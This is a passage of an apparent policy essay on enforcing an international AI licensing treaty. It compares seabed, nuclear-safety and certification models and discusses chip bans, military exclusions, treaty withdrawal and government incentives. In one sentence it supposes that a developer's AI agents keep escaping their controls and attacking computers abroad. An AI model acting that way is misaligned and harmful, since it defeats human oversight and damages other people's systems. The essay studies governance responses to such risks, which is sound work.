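The Authority can suspend or terminate a contract only if the company has ignored warnings and committed "serious, persistent and wilful violations" of the fundamental rules, or if it has defied a final, binding ruling. It can fine a company for lesser breaches. Except in an emergency, the Authority can't carry out any of these penalties until the company has had a reasonable opportunity to exhaust its remedies in court.

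These rules protect companies well, but they would be too slow and too narrow for AI. A developer that deliberately published dangerous weights would have committed a serious and willful violation, but not a persistent one. The contract terms are also hard to update because both sides must agree to any revision.

Other parts are worth copying. Judges can choose at least two scientific experts to sit with them without a vote, and every member state must treat the final ruling as enforceable on its territory. The Authority is also liable for the actual damage it causes by acting wrongfully, so a company that loses its contract unfairly can claim compensation from it.

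The comparison with the International Seabed Authority is weaker on enforcement. Governments gave the Authority control of seabed that none of them owned, which is much easier than giving an international body control of a company in their own country. By 2025 the Authority had issued contracts only for exploration, so it had not yet faced the hardest test of enforcement, which is closing a working mine.

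A company can also look for permission elsewhere. In April 2025 a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with exploration contracts from the Authority, applied for a mining permit from the United States, which has never joined the convention. An AI developer that feared losing an international license could likewise seek permission from a country outside the treaty.

### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

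Nuclear power relies on national licensing. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires each member state to license its plants, inspect them and enforce the license terms, including by "suspension, modification or revocation". The regulator must be effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. No international body can revoke a license or order a national regulator to do so.

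Member states instead review one another. Each submits a report on how it has met its obligations, and the others discuss it at a meeting held at least every three years. The debates are confidential. A majority of members can call an extra meeting. If two countries disagree about what the convention requires, they only have to consult.

The convention allows delay even for plants that can't be made safe. A government should plan to shut such a plant as soon as practically possible, but it may consider energy needs and the social and economic impact when setting the date. A government could use a similar clause to protect its leading AI developer.

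Three years between reviews is also far too long for AI. But national licensing has advantages. Regulators can act under laws their own courts already accept, and developers don't have to show their methods to inspectors from rival countries.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. In one version, a certified country would have to license large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. It would also have to show that it could enforce its rules.

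Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries. Governments usually hope that someone else will bear the burden of punishing a violator. The organization could make these trade rules a condition of certification, so that a government that kept trading with the violator would risk its own certificate.

Aviation already works partly like this. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well each country oversees its airlines. The US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country does not meet the agency's standards. Governments can also act alone. Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el Sheikh in 2015, after a Russian charter flight from there crashed in the Sinai.

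In shipping, ports can turn away or detain ships from countries that don't meet the standards. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. The increase is encouraging, but a country can pass a money laundering law and still catch few money launderers. The task force assesses effectiveness separately.

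### If the home state cooperates

Suppose inspectors find that a developer's managers falsified safety tests, and the home government agrees that the company should lose its license. All three designs can handle this case.

Under direct licensing, the agency's council would vote to revoke the license and the home state would enforce the decision. Most countries would first need to pass a law allowing this. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that a ruling by the International Court of Justice did not automatically bind American courts, so Congress would have to give the agency's orders legal force. The developer would probably appeal to the international tribunal and also sue at home on constitutional grounds, and the two courts might disagree.

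National licensing is simpler, because the regulator revokes the license under domestic law and the company appeals in domestic courts. Its weakness is that the company might apply for a new license abroad through a subsidiary. The treaty should therefore require every member to honor the revocation and apply it to the company's successors.

State certification would work in much the same way. The agency's only role in the case would be to check at its next audit that the regulator had acted.

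Direct licensing therefore adds little when the home state is competent and willing, and it exposes more of the developer's secrets to foreigners. It is more useful in a small country that hosts large data centers but has few specialists. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organization could monitor companies for such countries, while the home state imposed the penalties. Aviation regulators have received similar help. After a 2016 audit found safety problems in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train local staff.

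### If the home state refuses

A government is most likely to refuse to revoke a license when the developer is most valuable to it, for instance because its army uses the models or rivals are close behind. Under national licensing, the developer would then keep its license, though other governments could complain at the next review meeting.

Under direct licensing, the agency could still revoke the license, but police in the developer's home country would not enforce the revocation. The developer would keep its weights, staff and domestic data centers, and inspectors would probably lose access. Other member countries could still close the developer's data centers on their territory and forbid it to sell its services there.

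Under state certification, the agency could withdraw the country's certificate, but the trade penalties would fall on every developer there. If one of five developers had broken the rules, the other four would also lose customers and chips. The agency would probably hesitate to do this, especially to a large country. Trager and colleagues concede that if a key state left, others might follow, and the system might not survive.

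#### What trade pressure can achieve

Governments have occasionally closed an important national asset under foreign pressure. Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia agreed to close old Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of joining the European Union, which helped pay to dismantle them. Lithuania's plant, Ignalina, had supplied most of the country's electricity. But these were small countries that badly wanted to join a rich bloc. It is hard to think of anything comparable that other countries could offer the United States or China.

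Withholding chips would probably be the strongest trade measure. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modeled on a nuclear treaty rule that limits exports to countries without international safeguards. Countries that failed the agency's checks could not import large numbers of the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that the agreement would need few active members because the crucial suppliers are in only five places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiling would not help a country for long, because new chips quickly outperform old ones.

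A chip ban would put real pressure on a country that imports all its chips. It would work much less well against the United States, which is one of the suppliers and whose allies would have to turn against it. China already faces American limits on chip exports, so there is less left to withhold. Belfield points out that his agreement would at least give such a country a way to get the limits loosened, and that reward might work better than another threat. A ban also would not switch off the chips a developer already had, so it would be too slow if a model was dangerous now.

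The import ban would be harder to enforce. If an engineer used a banned model to help design a car, a customs officer couldn't tell from the car. A ban on one developer's own services is more practical, because its customers and compute providers know who they are dealing with. Even then, importing countries might not want to give up a model their own companies relied on.

#### Voiding a license abroad

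Combining the designs would probably work better than using any one alone. National regulators would issue and revoke licenses, but the agency could ask a regulator to revoke a license within a set period, such as 14 days. If the regulator refused, the council could declare the license void everywhere outside the home country. Other members would then have to deny the developer access to chips, rented compute and customers. The home country would lose its own certificate only if it helped the developer get around the ban.

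The home state should not vote on whether to revoke its own company's license. The seabed convention's original text similarly excluded the sponsoring state when the council decided whether to reject a company's plan despite a favorable recommendation.

This would spare the country's other developers, but it might not stop the offending one. A company that earned 40 percent of its revenue abroad would keep the other 60 percent, and its government might replace what it lost. If the company had falsified tests to win customers, the penalty might be enough. But if its agents kept escaping their controls, they could still attack computers in countries where the company could no longer sell.

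### If the developer is the state or its military

Most international rules leave out military activity. The IAEA convention applies only to civil nuclear power plants on land, so it doesn't cover reactors in submarines. The United Nations convention lets a state exempt disputes about its military activities from binding settlement. It also doesn't require a state to disclose information if doing so would harm its essential security interests.

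AI rules make similar exceptions for military and national security systems. Trager and colleagues exclude AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence use, partly because they expect arms control to take longer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act excludes systems made exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and that similar exclusions are found across the countries the paper covers. Any rules for these systems are often unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether they exist.

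The exclusion could become an easy way to escape revocation. A government could buy a developer that had lost its license, or hire its engineers for a defense project, and keep using the same weights. The treaty could limit the exclusion to models that nobody outside the government had ever used, and bar developers from claiming it after an investigation had begun. But only the government concerned would know whether it was following these rules.

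None of the three designs deals with a military developer well:

- **Direct licensing.** The agency could license a state-owned company, as the seabed authority can contract with governments and state enterprises. But if it revoked the license, it would be asking the licensee to enforce the order against itself.
- **National licensing.** One part of the government would have to shut down another, and the president or prime minister could overrule it.
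- **State certification.** The agency could withdraw the country's certificate, but a military program has no exports to lose. Other states could withhold chips, if they knew about the program.

A license can't do much here, so governments would need to bind themselves directly, as they do in arms control. Under the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft, each government would promise to neither carry out nor permit training above the limit, and would have to place nearly all its AI chips in declared facilities open to inspection.

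Some states would still cheat. Scher and colleagues would support the United States and China independently checking on each other, including through their own intelligence gathering. Their plan also includes sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, action to disrupt a dangerous project. Disruption might be possible against a weak state, but attacking a data center in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war. The main remaining pressure on the most powerful states would be the fear that a rival would break the limits too.

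### Withdrawing from the treaty

A government under pressure could also leave the treaty. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects that if members can't switch off one another's chips, great powers would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Finke recommends requiring four months' notice of withdrawal. He is concerned that a country outside the agreement might start building a large data center, which has taken as little as four months, and that members would need to be free to respond before that country caught up. Four months would be fairly short, since 72 percent of the agreements in a sample of 86 required longer notice.

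A short notice period for withdrawing from the treaty would make revocation easier to evade. Suppose the agency revoked a license on January 1 and the tribunal took six months to hear the appeal. If the home state gave notice on January 2, it would leave in early May, almost two months before the ruling. The treaty should therefore keep earlier revocations in force after a member leaves and require the remaining members to continue enforcing them.

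Leaving out the withdrawal clause would not solve the problem. Finke notes that under general treaty law a country usually can't withdraw from a treaty that has no such clause, but governments would be more reluctant to sign such a treaty. They might leave anyway. The United Nations does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, but North Korea has built nuclear weapons.

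Countries would be less likely to leave if membership benefited them. A country that left could lose its chip imports, its seat on the council and early warnings about incidents elsewhere. Belfield would also have the agency promote AI research and share access to its benefits, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. This would matter most to countries without a leading developer, but they are also the least likely to leave to protect one.

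### Whether governments would agree to it

The obvious objection is that no government would let a foreign body close its leading AI company. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that powerful states share fewer interests in AI than in aviation or in nuclear power, where they all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it. Excluding China would leave some of the most important developers outside the system.

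The best reply is that each government would also gain power over its rivals' companies. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Under those conditions, a government has little reason to restrain its own developers, but it might if the same rules bound everyone else. Belfield similarly argues that countries with strict rules would not tolerate "compute havens", which would attract developers by leaving them unregulated.

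How convincing this argument is depends on how many of the companies are based in a given country. Suppose there are five licensees, each with a 2 percent chance per year of doing something that justifies revocation. Suppose also that losing a company costs its home country $500 billion, while leaving a dangerous one in business costs every other country $200 billion.

A country with one of the five developers would face an expected cost of $10 billion a year (2 percent of $500 billion) and gain $16 billion from controls on the other four. A country with three would face a cost of $30 billion and gain only $8 billion. The treaty would be worthwhile for that country only if it believed that a dangerous foreign company would do it at least $750 billion of harm. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the country with the most developers would gain the least from the treaty, even though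 its participation matters most.

The calculation probably overstates the treaty's cost to that country. A government would revoke some of these licenses anyway, because a dangerous company threatens the government's own citizens first. The treaty costs the country something only when the agency wants to revoke a license and the government doesn't. If the agency and the government agreed half the time, the cost to the country with three companies would fall to $15 billion, and the country would need to expect only $375 billion of harm.

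Governments might also sign a treaty and later refuse to comply. When they sign, they don't know whose company will break the rules first, so a strict treaty can look fair to all of them. Once the agency names a company, that company's home government knows what it stands to lose. The treaty should therefore fix the penalties for refusal in advance and apply them automatically unless the council votes to stop them. The home government would then have to persuade other governments to spare it, and could no longer rely on their reluctance to act.
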